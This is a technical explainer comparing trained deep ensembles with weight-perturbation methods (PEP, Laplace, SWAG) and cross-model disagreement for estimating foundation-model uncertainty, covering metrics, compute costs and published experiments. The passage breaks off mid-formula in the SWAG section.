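# Can small weight perturbations replace trained ensembles for estimating foundation-model uncertainty?

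## What does an ensemble reveal about a model's reliability?

In machine learning, an ensemble combines the outputs of several models given the same input. This tends to make predictions more accurate. Disagreement among the models also warns of error, since they cannot all be right when their outputs differ. This warning is useful because a neural network's own confidence can mislead. A network can assign 95% probability to the wrong class, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out, and a user who sees only that number has no reason to check the prediction.

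A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs fit the examples in a dataset. A foundation model is a large network that a developer trains once on broad data and that others reuse for many tasks, from answering questions to steering robots. A trained ensemble consists of several models of the same design, each trained separately from a different random start. A perturbed ensemble takes much less computation to create because it consists of copies of one trained model, with small random changes added to each copy's weights. Whether the perturbed copies can replace the separately trained models depends on what a trained ensemble measures and which part of that a user needs.

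### Two kinds of uncertainty

If a language model gives a 50% chance of heads on a fair coin, no extra training data would improve the forecast. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) therefore uses the coin as its example of irreducible (or "aleatoric") uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned mostly from English text and then meets a language with few written resources. A user can accept the odds when the uncertainty is irreducible, but when it is epistemic, it is sensible to distrust the output or collect more data for that kind of input.

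The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Someone who knew the coin's exact position and speed could predict the toss with better than 50% accuracy. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction holds only within a chosen model of the situation, and Gillis and Trappenberg also treat it as a modelling convention. An ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on the kind of model and the input features used.

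### How a trained ensemble works

Combining models to raise accuracy is an old trick. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, put it to work on uncertainty. Fix one network design and one training set. Draw M different sets of random starting weights (they recommend M = 5). Train each network on its own, on all the data but in a different shuffled order, with a loss that rewards honest probabilities. Then feed every network the same input x and average the probabilities that come out:

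$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_1(y \mid x) + p_2(y \mid x) + \cdots + p_M(y \mid x)}{M}$$

Here p_m(y | x) is the probability that member m assigns to answer y.

The members differ only in their random starting weights and the random order in which they see the examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each member a different sample of the data, a common practice with decision trees, but got worse results. A standard resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each network has less to learn from. Random starting weights and shuffling gave enough variety without resampling.

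On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, one of their networks misclassified 22.2% of the images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. Most of the improvement came with the first five networks, which matters because each one requires a full training run.

They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, for which no digit is correct. The averaged probabilities became more spread out as the ensemble size M grew, as one would hope. But the members agreed most closely on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Models trained on the same digits can share a mistake, and comparing their predictions will not reveal it. Agreement is therefore a much weaker reason to trust a prediction than disagreement is to doubt it.

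### Separating disagreement from doubt

An averaged probability of 60% can arise in two ways. Every member may give 60%, or some may be nearly certain while others lean the opposite way. To tell these apart, researchers use entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p_c over the possible answers c,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

This is 0 when one answer takes all the probability and largest when every answer is equally likely. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

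$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{MI}$$

The mean member entropy is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, and it represents irreducible uncertainty. The mutual information (MI) represents epistemic uncertainty. It is the average amount by which the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction would fall if one learned which member's weights to use. If all members give the same probabilities, learning this changes nothing and MI is 0.

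Take a yes-or-no question, and let each member give a probability of "yes":

| Members' probabilities | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.6, 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.478 | 0.195 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

The two ensembles of three have the same average prediction and the same total entropy, so the combined forecast alone cannot distinguish them. The members that all predict 0.6 are equally uncertain, while those that predict 0.95, 0.6 and 0.25 disagree with one another, and the mutual information of about 0.195 nats measures that disagreement.

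The two members at 0.6 and 0.4 favour opposite answers, but only weakly, so their mutual information is close to zero. Wimmer and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, as Gillis and Trappenberg recount. Mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty when members are each unsure but in different ways. Some researchers therefore compare the members pair by pair instead. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added up how far each member's probabilities lie from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions). Dividing their sum by M gives exactly the mutual information.

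When the output is a quantity rather than a choice among answers, variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Each member predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances represents irreducible uncertainty, and the variance of the means measures disagreement between members. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) also uses variance, in place of mutual information, because mutual information has no tractable estimator for models as large as language models.

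Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to be the uncertainty that more data would reduce, but the members of a trained ensemble all learn from the same data, so their disagreement can come only from randomness in training. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much this leaves out. They randomly reweighted the training examples to imitate drawing a fresh dataset, and trained a whole ensemble on each reweighted version. This let them split the mutual information into a part due to the data and a part due to training randomness. Across four classification tasks, the data part was on average 0.21 to 0.55 times the size of the training part. An ordinary trained ensemble recovered 83% to 94% of the training part and ranked the test inputs in much the same order.

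By this accounting, a trained ensemble captures the larger share of epistemic uncertainty. However, the accounting relies on a proof that assumes very large samples and a correctly specified model, and Jain and Bates concede that the second assumption looks tenuous for deep networks. In two of the four tasks, all the ensemble members also started from the same pretrained network, so the measurement excluded random variation from pretraining. Pretraining is the expensive stage for a foundation model, and hardly anyone can repeat it.

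### How to score a warning signal

Five measures recur in studies of ensembles, and they do not all test the same thing.

Negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.6 scores 0.51 and a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome, where the correct answer counts as 1 and the others as 0. Lower is better for both, and forecasters get their best expected score on either by reporting the probabilities they believe. For example, if an event happens 60% of the time, a forecast of 0.6 has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.673, the lowest of any forecast, while a forecast of 0.9 averages 0.984.

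Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. If a model was right on 70 of the 100 answers it gave at 90% confidence, that bin has a gap of 0.20. The result depends on the choice of bins, as Gillis and Trappenberg warn. A model can also have an ECE of 0 even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. This happens, for example, when it gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time.

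AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that an uncertainty score ranks a randomly chosen error as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Researchers also use AUROC to test whether a score identifies out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

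Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the same inputs. It is the share of input pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four inputs make six pairs, so if the rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, τ is 5/6 − 1/6 = 4/6, or about 0.67. τ ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

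A low-compute substitute for a trained ensemble might succeed in any of three ways. It might tend to give wrong answers higher uncertainty scores than right ones, which AUROC tests. Its probabilities might be calibrated, which ECE tests directly; negative log-likelihood and the Brier score improve with both calibration and sharpness. Or its disagreement might match that of a trained ensemble on each input, which one can check by computing Kendall's τ between the two sets of scores or by comparing their sizes.

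Doing well in one sense guarantees little about the others. Dividing every disagreement score by ten leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. A hospital that sends the most doubtful 5% of its scans to a second reader would still send the same scans, but anyone who read the score as an amount of uncertainty would be wrong by a factor of ten. Jain and Bates found a similar difference in scale. They approximated how the weights of a single trained digit classifier would move if the training data changed, and computed mutual information from 100 of these approximate models. The scores correlated with those from dropout, a method that repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off, but were an order of magnitude smaller. Jain and Bates suspect that a single model lacks the variation that comes from separate training runs.

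Negative log-likelihood, Brier score and ECE are all computed from the averaged forecast, so they don't measure how much the members disagree. Three members that predict 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 get the same scores as three that predict 0.95, 0.6 and 0.25, because both sets average to 0.6. Better calibration after averaging perturbed copies is therefore useful, but it doesn't show that the copies disagree more where the model is less reliable.

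Checking whether weight perturbations match a trained ensemble is an indirect test of their uncertainty estimates. It is convenient when the correct answers aren't available, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe trained ensembles as the de facto gold standard for this kind of work. But a method that closely matched an ensemble would also reproduce its failures, such as when its members confidently agree that a letter I is a 1. There are also broader doubts about whether trained ensembles are a sound standard for comparison.

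### The question in 2024

Many foundation models don't output answers that can be marked right or wrong. An embedding model, for example, turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called its representation, which other models then use. In *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed calling an input's representation reliable if the models built on top of it consistently make accurate predictions for that input. This is closest to the ranking sense of reliability, because the aim is to identify in advance the inputs on which later tasks will go wrong. To estimate reliability without data from those tasks, they compared several separately trained embedding models and checked whether each placed the same reference examples near the input.

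According to MIT's July 2024 article on the work, *How to assess a general-purpose AI model's reliability before it's deployed*, one limitation of the method is that it requires training an ensemble of large foundation models, which takes a lot of computation. The researchers hoped to find a way to get ensemble members with less computation, and mentioned slightly perturbing a single model as one possibility. In the MIT News version of the article, Marco Pavone, a Stanford engineer who was not involved in the research, said he looked forward to extensions that would work without an ensemble, so that the approach could scale to foundation-size models.

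## What does an ensemble of foundation models cost, and what does perturbation save?

Each member of an ensemble must be trained, stored and run on every input. Perturbation cuts training to a single run and storage to little more than one copy of the model. It doesn't reduce the compute needed to run the members, which can be the largest expense for a heavily used model.

### Training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, nearly every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass (computing an output from an input) through a model with N weights, or parameters, therefore takes about 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for code, explains why this takes about twice as many operations as the forward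 pass: the computer has to find how the error changes with the weights and also how it changes with each layer's inputs. That makes 6N operations per token, and a full training run on D tokens takes

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this approximation, which leaves out attention, the step that combines information from earlier tokens. By the paper's formulas, attention increases the computation by a fraction n/(12d), where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the width of the model. At a width of 4,096, common for 7-billion-parameter models, attention adds about 8% for a context of 4,096 tokens but about 200% for one of 100,000. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also includes a term for the vocabulary, and finds that 2N becomes accurate as models grow, provided the context stays short.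 The approximation is good enough for comparing ensembles, but it understates the computation needed to run a model on very long documents.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7×10⁹) × (2×10¹²) = 8.4×10²² operations, so training an ensemble of ten takes 8.4×10²³. A perturbed ensemble needs only one training run, which saves about 7.6×10²³ operations. Someone who starts from a published model doesn't need to do that run either.

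The largest models take far more computation to train. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. That is almost 6,000 times the example above, and nine more such runs would take 4.5×10²⁷ operations. These estimates are rough because developers often keep the details private. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI estimates 1.5×10²⁶ operations, labels the figure "Speculative" and gives a likely range of 5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and newer models without a published estimate may have taken more.

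Single runs of this size are becoming less unusual. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ training operations, and Epoch extrapolates that there will be around 30 by the start of 2027. But a developer that can pay for ten runs could instead train one model with ten times the computation. Training computation for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so that model would be about 17 months ahead of the trend.

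### Running the members

Every member needs its own forward pass, whether its weights came from a separate training run or from added noise. In the example, each member takes 1.4×10¹⁰ operations per token and ten members take 1.4×10¹¹. After about 5.4 trillion tokens, running the ensemble has used as much compute as the nine training runs that perturbation avoided.

For an ensemble of M members, the two costs are equal after T tokens, where

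$$M \cdot 2N \cdot T = (M-1)\cdot 6ND \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 3D\,\frac{M-1}{M}$$

The break-even point depends on the amount of training data and the number of members, but not on the number of parameters, because training and inference compute grow in the same proportion as a model gets bigger. It is always less than three times the number of training tokens.

This affects how much perturbation saves overall. The table gives the total cost of training and running ten members of the example model, in units of 10²² operations:

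| Tokens processed after training | Trained ensemble | Perturbed ensemble | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 100 billion | 85.4 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 5.4 trillion | 159.6 | 84 | 1.9 |
| 50 trillion | 784 | 708.4 | 1.1 |

A laboratory that checks a model before release might process a few billion tokens, and using perturbation instead of a trained ensemble would save it nearly nine-tenths of the cost. A popular chat service that ran all ten members on every request would save a much smaller proportion and pay ten times the running cost of a single model. It would do better to run the ensemble only on requests where an error would be serious.

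### Storage and access

At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up 14 gigabytes, and ten separately trained members take up 140. A perturbed ensemble needs 14 gigabytes plus ten seeds, the starting numbers for the pseudo-random number generator that produces the noise. The generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so anyone who has the original weights, the generator, the noise scale σ and a member's seed can rebuild that member. An ensemble made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the frozen weights, needs more storage than a perturbed ensemble but less than a separately trained one, because each member adds a file that is often less than 1% of the model's size.

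Perturbation saves disk space but doesn't necessarily save working memory. If all ten perturbed copies run at the same time, each normally needs its own 14 gigabytes, as a trained member would. Building them one after another in the same memory avoids this but takes longer, because the computer has to generate 7 billion random numbers for each member. Running a large batch of inputs through one member before building the next keeps that delay small.

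Perturbing a model requires access to its weights. Closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o run on their developers' servers and return only outputs, so outside users can't perturb them, however much computation they have. The developers can, but a hospital or regulator that wanted an independent check would have to find a method that works from outputs alone. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the developers' results.

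### Language models that researchers pretrained repeatedly

A few groups have pretrained the same model repeatedly, mostly with small models. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of BERT-Base, a 12-layer language model that Google introduced in 2018. The versions share a design, data and training settings and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples, as the members of a trained ensemble do. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours.

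They then fine-tuned each version on several language tasks, repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds, so that they could compare models that shared a pretraining run with models that did not. In one task, MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Two models from the same pretraining run gave the same answer on 93.6% of examples, and two from different runs on 90.1%. On trickier examples, which a model gets wrong if it relies on cues such as shared words, agreement was 88.3% for models from the same run and 81.9% for models from different runs. In both cases, models from different runs disagreed about one and a half times as often. On most of the other tasks, their agreement was only one or two percentage points lower than that of models from the same run.

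So models that share one pretraining run can miss much of the disagreement between separate runs, especially on inputs unlike the training examples. A warning is most useful on those inputs, because accuracy on the trickier examples varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining run. Perturbed copies share a pretraining run, as did the ensemble members in two of Jain and Bates's tasks.

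Unlike BERT, which fills in missing words, the models in a later collection write text one token at a time, as chatbots do. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All ten runs at each size used the same dataset of about 300 billion tokens. The seed determined the starting weights and how the training software shuffled and grouped the documents.

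Within each size, the runs mostly reached similar accuracy but often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. On multiple-choice questions, κ between runs was about 0.5 at the end of training, down from about 0.7 early on, when the models were barely better than guessing. They suspect that the models had all first converged on the same wrong answers.

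In two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, the training loss jumped and the final accuracy was unusually low. Members of an ensemble that included them would disagree partly because some were poorly trained, so anyone who uses the collection as a reference should report results with and without these two runs.

These collections allow a direct test of perturbation on language models. A researcher can add noise to one of the models, rank a set of inputs by how much the noisy copies disagree, and compare that ranking with the one from separately trained models. The test is limited to relatively small models, though. By the 6ND approximation, a run with 410 million parameters and 300 billion tokens takes 7.4×10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of the computation for one run of the 7-billion-parameter example. The nearest equivalent at that larger size is a set of ten Llama-2-7B models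 that Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024. According to van der Wal and colleagues, those models had not been made public. Each was trained on only 210 billion tokens, so all ten together took about as much computation as a single run on 2 trillion.

### Borrowing models from other developers

Another way to avoid repeated training is to compare models that different developers have already trained. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a method that needs only the text each model generates, so it also works on closed models.

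The usual check on a language model's confidence is self-consistency: ask the same question several times and see whether the answers match. This fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore also compared each model's answers with those of its peers. They used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. An embedding model converted each answer into a representation of its meaning, which let the researchers compute how similar any two answers were. If s_self is the average similarity among one model's own answers and s_cross is their average similarity to the peers' answers, the scores are

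$$\text{AU} = 1 - s_{\text{self}}, \qquad \text{EU} = s_{\text{self}} - s_{\text{cross}}, \qquad \text{TU} = \text{AU} + \text{EU} = 1 - s_{\text{cross}}$$

If a model gives the same wrong date every time, s_self is 1 and its aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is 0, so a self-consistency check misses the error. But if its average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.4, its epistemic uncertainty (EU) and total uncertainty (TU) are both 0.6.

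"Epistemic" has a broader meaning here than in a trained ensemble. The five models differ in training data, design and ability as well as random seed, so EU reflects uncertainty about which model to trust.

The experiments covered ten tasks with 100 questions each, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers took two answers from each of the five models for TU and ten answers from one model for AU. These are the AUROC values for some of the tasks, averaged over the five models:

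| Task | AU (self-consistency) | EU (disagreement with peers) | TU (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

Disagreement with peers predicts errors poorly by itself, and on three of these five tasks it is barely better than chance. It helps because it catches errors that self-consistency misses. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, the wrong ones had clearly higher EU than the right ones. The sum of AU and EU also did better than AU alone for larger closed models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to a still weak 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

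Sampling more answers from one model did not match the ensemble. On TriviaQA, 20 answers from one model gave an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the model, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.84 to 0.93. The size of the gain is uncertain because 100 questions is a small sample and the main TriviaQA results are somewhat lower than those in this comparison.

The extra models added little computation because the total number of answers stayed at ten. On a single graphics processor, the TriviaQA test took 392 seconds with five models and 244 with one, with the difference coming from loading the additional models. A perturbed ensemble could divide its answers among its copies in the same way. For users who already sample ten answers per question, an ensemble need not require ten times as much computation.

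Comparing a model with its peers can also make its uncertainty estimate worse. Meta's Llama was the most accurate of the five models on the mathematics questions, but the comparison lowered the AUROC of its uncertainty estimate from 0.727 to 0.626. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that disagreement with less reliable models can count against a strong model's correct answers. Disagreement is also less informative on tasks with many acceptable answers, because two good summaries may have little in common. And if the models learned the same mistake from similar training data, they will agree on it and the comparison won't detect it.

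In the same paper, the researchers tested perturbation directly by replacing the four peers with noisy copies of the model under test. They kept the main components of each weight matrix intact and added random noise to the rest. The noisy copies sometimes improved on self-consistency, but by less overall than models from other developers did. The researchers had expected near-identical copies to do poorly, because if the copies answer as the original does, s_cross is close to s_self and EU is close to zero, even when the answer is wrong. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that the team tried many more complex approaches and that using models from different companies worked best.

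That result counts against perturbation for flagging wrong answers, at least with this kind of noise. It is weaker evidence on whether noisy copies match a trained ensemble, because separately trained versions of one model would also share their data and design, and might also do worse than models from rival companies. Borrowing also works only if comparable models are available. A company that has trained a robot policy on its own hardware may find none, and perturbing its one model may be the only option that needs no further training.

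## How is an ensemble made from one trained model?

Climate scientists also make ensembles by perturbing a single model. A climate model contains parameters whose values observations don't determine, such as how readily a rising cloud mixes with the air around it. Modellers run the model many times with different plausible values and see how far the projections spread. They call this a perturbed-parameter ensemble. *PEP* (Mehrtash, Abolmaesumi and colleagues, 2020) cites climate studies from 2011 and 2012 as forerunners of its own method, Parameter Ensembling by Perturbation, which varies the weights of a neural network.

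Each parameter of a climate model has a physical meaning, so an expert can propose a plausible range for it. Nobody can do that for one weight among the millions in a neural network, so anyone who perturbs the weights needs another way to decide how large the noise should be and whether some weights should get more of it than others.

### Parameter Ensembling by Perturbation

PEP adds noise of the same size to every weight. Let θ* be the full list of trained weights. To make member j, draw one random number per weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiply them all by the noise scale σ, and add them to θ*:

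$$\theta_j = \theta^* + \sigma\,\varepsilon_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

This is the same as drawing θ_j from N(θ*, σ²I). The identity matrix I means the noise on each weight is independent and equally large on average. The method makes m copies this way, runs them all on the same input and averages their probabilities, as in a trained ensemble.

That leaves σ. Mehrtash and colleagues choose the value that maximises the log-likelihood of the averaged prediction on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that the model didn't train on:

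$$\mathbb{L}(\sigma) = \sum_i \ln\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L_i(\theta_j)\right)$$

Here L_i(θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the correct answer for example i. Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the ensemble's negative log-likelihood.

The ImageNet experiments used six published networks, with noise added to the weights of the convolutional layers. σ was chosen on 5,000 held-out labelled images using golden-section search, which looks for a single peak by repeatedly discarding the part of the range that can't contain it. Seven steps over the range from 0.00005 to 0.005 narrow σ to within about 0.0002. With five copies per step, the search takes roughly 200,000 forward passes, far fewer than the 1.28 million needed to go through ImageNet's training images once. The best σ was between 0.001 and 0.003 for all six networks. The final ensembles had ten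 copies each.

PEP needs labels for the held-out examples, but it doesn't need gradients, the original training data or any change to the network's design.

### Why the likelihood rises and then collapses

When σ is 0, every copy is identical to the original. For InceptionV3, one of the six networks, adding noise raised the log-likelihood at first, even though training had already tuned the weights. The log-likelihood peaked at a σ of about 0.0019 and then fell steeply. Mehrtash and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in many other networks.

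They suggest that a little noise leaves each copy about as accurate as the original but makes the copies' errors less alike, so averaging reduces them. The logarithm in the log-likelihood magnifies this benefit. Suppose the original network gives the correct class a probability of only 1%, and the copies average 4%. The log-likelihood of that example rises by 1.39. If the copies also lower a correct 99% prediction to 97%, the log-likelihood of that example falls by only 0.02, so the gain on the first example can offset almost 70 such losses.

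Some individual copies of InceptionV3 also improved a little at small σ, so the trained weights weren't quite the best for the held-out images. But the ensemble kept improving at much higher noise levels than single copies did.

Past the peak, the individual copies stop working because each layer further distorts an already distorted input. Averaging can't recover information that every copy has lost. In the extreme case, the averaged prediction is spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the log-likelihood per image drops to −6.9, compared with about −1 for the original InceptionV3.

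### The mathematics of the gain

For small σ, a short derivation shows what determines the gain. Expand the probability of the correct answer around the trained weights:

$$L_i(\theta^*+\sigma\varepsilon) \approx L_i(\theta^*) + \sigma\,\varepsilon^\top\nabla L_i(\theta^*) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top \nabla^2 L_i(\theta^*)\,\varepsilon$$

The gradient ∇L_i lists how fast L_i changes with each weight, and the Hessian ∇²L_i is the matrix of second derivatives. Now average over the noise. The gradient term vanishes because the noise is positive as often as negative. In the last term, products of the noise on two different weights also average to zero, while the square of each noise value averages to 1. Only the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries is left. This sum is the Laplacian, written Δ:

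$$\mathbb{E}\,[L_i] \approx L_i(\theta^*) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta L_i(\theta^*)$$

The cubic terms vanish by symmetry, so the error is of order σ⁴. Taking logarithms, and using ln(a + b) ≈ ln a + b/a for small b, gives the gain over the original model:

$$B_\sigma \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\Delta L_i(\theta^*)}{L_i(\theta^*)}$$

Differentiating ln L_i twice shows that ΔL_i/L_i = Δ ln L_i + ‖∇ ln L_i‖². Substituting this into the sum gives the result of Mehrtash and colleagues:

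$$B_\sigma \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left[\Delta\mathcal{L}(\theta^*) + \mathrm{Tr}\,\tilde F(\theta^*)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_i \ln L_i, \quad \tilde F = \sum_i \nabla\ln L_i\,\nabla\ln L_i^\top$$

The curvature term Δℒ measures how the log-likelihood bends around the trained weights. It is negative near a peak, and noise lowers the log-likelihood more when the peak is sharper. The Fisher term Tr F̃ is the trace of the empirical Fisher information, which is the sum of the squared lengths of the examples' gradients, so it is never negative. At an optimum the gradients of different examples cancel, but their squared lengths do not, so the Fisher term is large when some correct answers have low probability. A few difficult or mislabelled examples can therefore account for much of the gain.

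The two terms cancel on average if the model's probabilities are right. To see why, suppose each answer y occurs with exactly the probability p(y) that the model gives it. The average of ΔL/L is then

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{\Delta p(y)}{p(y)} = \Delta\sum_y p(y) = \Delta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are. A model with a single weight w makes this concrete. Let it answer "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^−w), and suppose training has set this to 0.9. These are the average terms per example for three different frequencies of "yes" in new data:

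| "Yes" is correct | Curvature term | Fisher term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of the time | −0.09 | 0.034 | −0.056 |
| 90% of the time | −0.09 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 70% of the time | −0.09 | 0.250 | 0.160 |

Noise leaves the calibrated model's score unchanged (to this order), worsens the underconfident model's score, and improves the overconfident model's score. An overfitted model usually belongs in the bottom row because it has learned accidental details of its training examples, which makes it more confident on new data than its accuracy justifies. In a deep network, the curvature term can also become positive, because the best weights for the training data may not be near a peak for new data.

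Mehrtash and colleagues checked this on three small image classifiers. They saved each network after every pass through the training data and measured overfitting as the test loss minus the training loss. Both the gain from perturbation and the best σ grew with overfitting. Noise also improved the log-likelihood of InceptionV3, which was slightly underconfident on the held-out images, so overconfidence isn't the only source of gain.

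The formula describes only the start of the curve. If the bracketed term is positive, the predicted gain grows with σ² without limit, so the peak must come from the higher-order terms that the derivation leaves out.

For foundation models, PEP's search might settle on a σ close to zero, because developers often pretrain on each document only about once, which leaves little room for overfitting. The copies would then barely disagree, even on inputs unlike the training data. PEP's rule suits someone who wants better averaged probabilities, and it improved them for most of the ImageNet networks. To get a warning signal, researchers have also chosen σ from the spread of the resulting scores, which needs no labels, or raised σ until accuracy fell by a tolerated amount.

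### Noise from curvature

Equal noise treats every weight alike, but some weights matter more than others. A covariance matrix Σ describes noise of any shape, including noise that is larger on some weights or that moves several weights together. If f(x) is one of the model's outputs for input x and the noise is small, the variance across copies is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] \approx \nabla f(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,\nabla f(x)$$

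PEP adds noise of equal variance to every weight, so this variance becomes σ²‖∇f(x)‖². The copies therefore disagree most on inputs whose outputs are most sensitive to the weights, regardless of how precisely the training data determined those weights.

The Laplace approximation takes the training data into account. As defined in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (2023), it draws the weights from N(θ*, H⁻¹), where H is the Hessian of the training loss, including any penalty on large weights. It therefore adds less noise in directions where the loss rises more steeply. This normal distribution approximates the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights that are plausible given the data.

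In a model with two weights whose curvatures are 100 and 1, the Laplace approximation gives the weights noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Suppose the output for photo A depends only on the first weight and the output for photo B only on the second, with equal sensitivity. Equal noise on both weights would make the copies disagree by the same amount on both photos, but Laplace noise makes the variance of their outputs 100 times as large for photo B, because the training data barely constrain the second weight.

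*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits MacKay with the first extensive study of the method, in 1992. The difficulty is the size of H, which has about 5×10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Keeping only the diagonal makes it manageable but ignores pairs of weights whose changes offset each other, a limitation that *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) also notes. A Kronecker factorisation keeps some of these relationships by approximating each layer's Hessian as a product of two smaller matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs then needs about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion.

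Another option is to perturb only the last layer. This also reduces the computation needed to run the ensemble, because the earlier layers need to run only once per input. The drawback is that if the earlier layers map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, each member gives the same output for both.

*Laplace Redux* (2021) introduced a software library for these variants, which work on already trained networks. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) applies the approximation to models of images and text. Computing the curvature requires gradients on the training data. If those data are private, a user has to substitute other data, and the noise will then reflect how tightly the substitute data constrain the weights.

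### Noise from the path of training

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox et al., 2019) introduced Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian (SWAG), which estimates the shape of the noise from how the weights move during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time. Developers normally shrink the adjustments towards the end so that the weights settle. SWAG instead continues training with a constant step size, so the weights keep moving around a region of low loss, and it saves them at regular intervals.

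The average of these snapshots, θ_SWA, becomes the centre of the ensemble. New members come from

$$\mathcal{N}\left(\theta_{\text{SWA}},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\right)\right), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\,\hat D\hat D^\top$$

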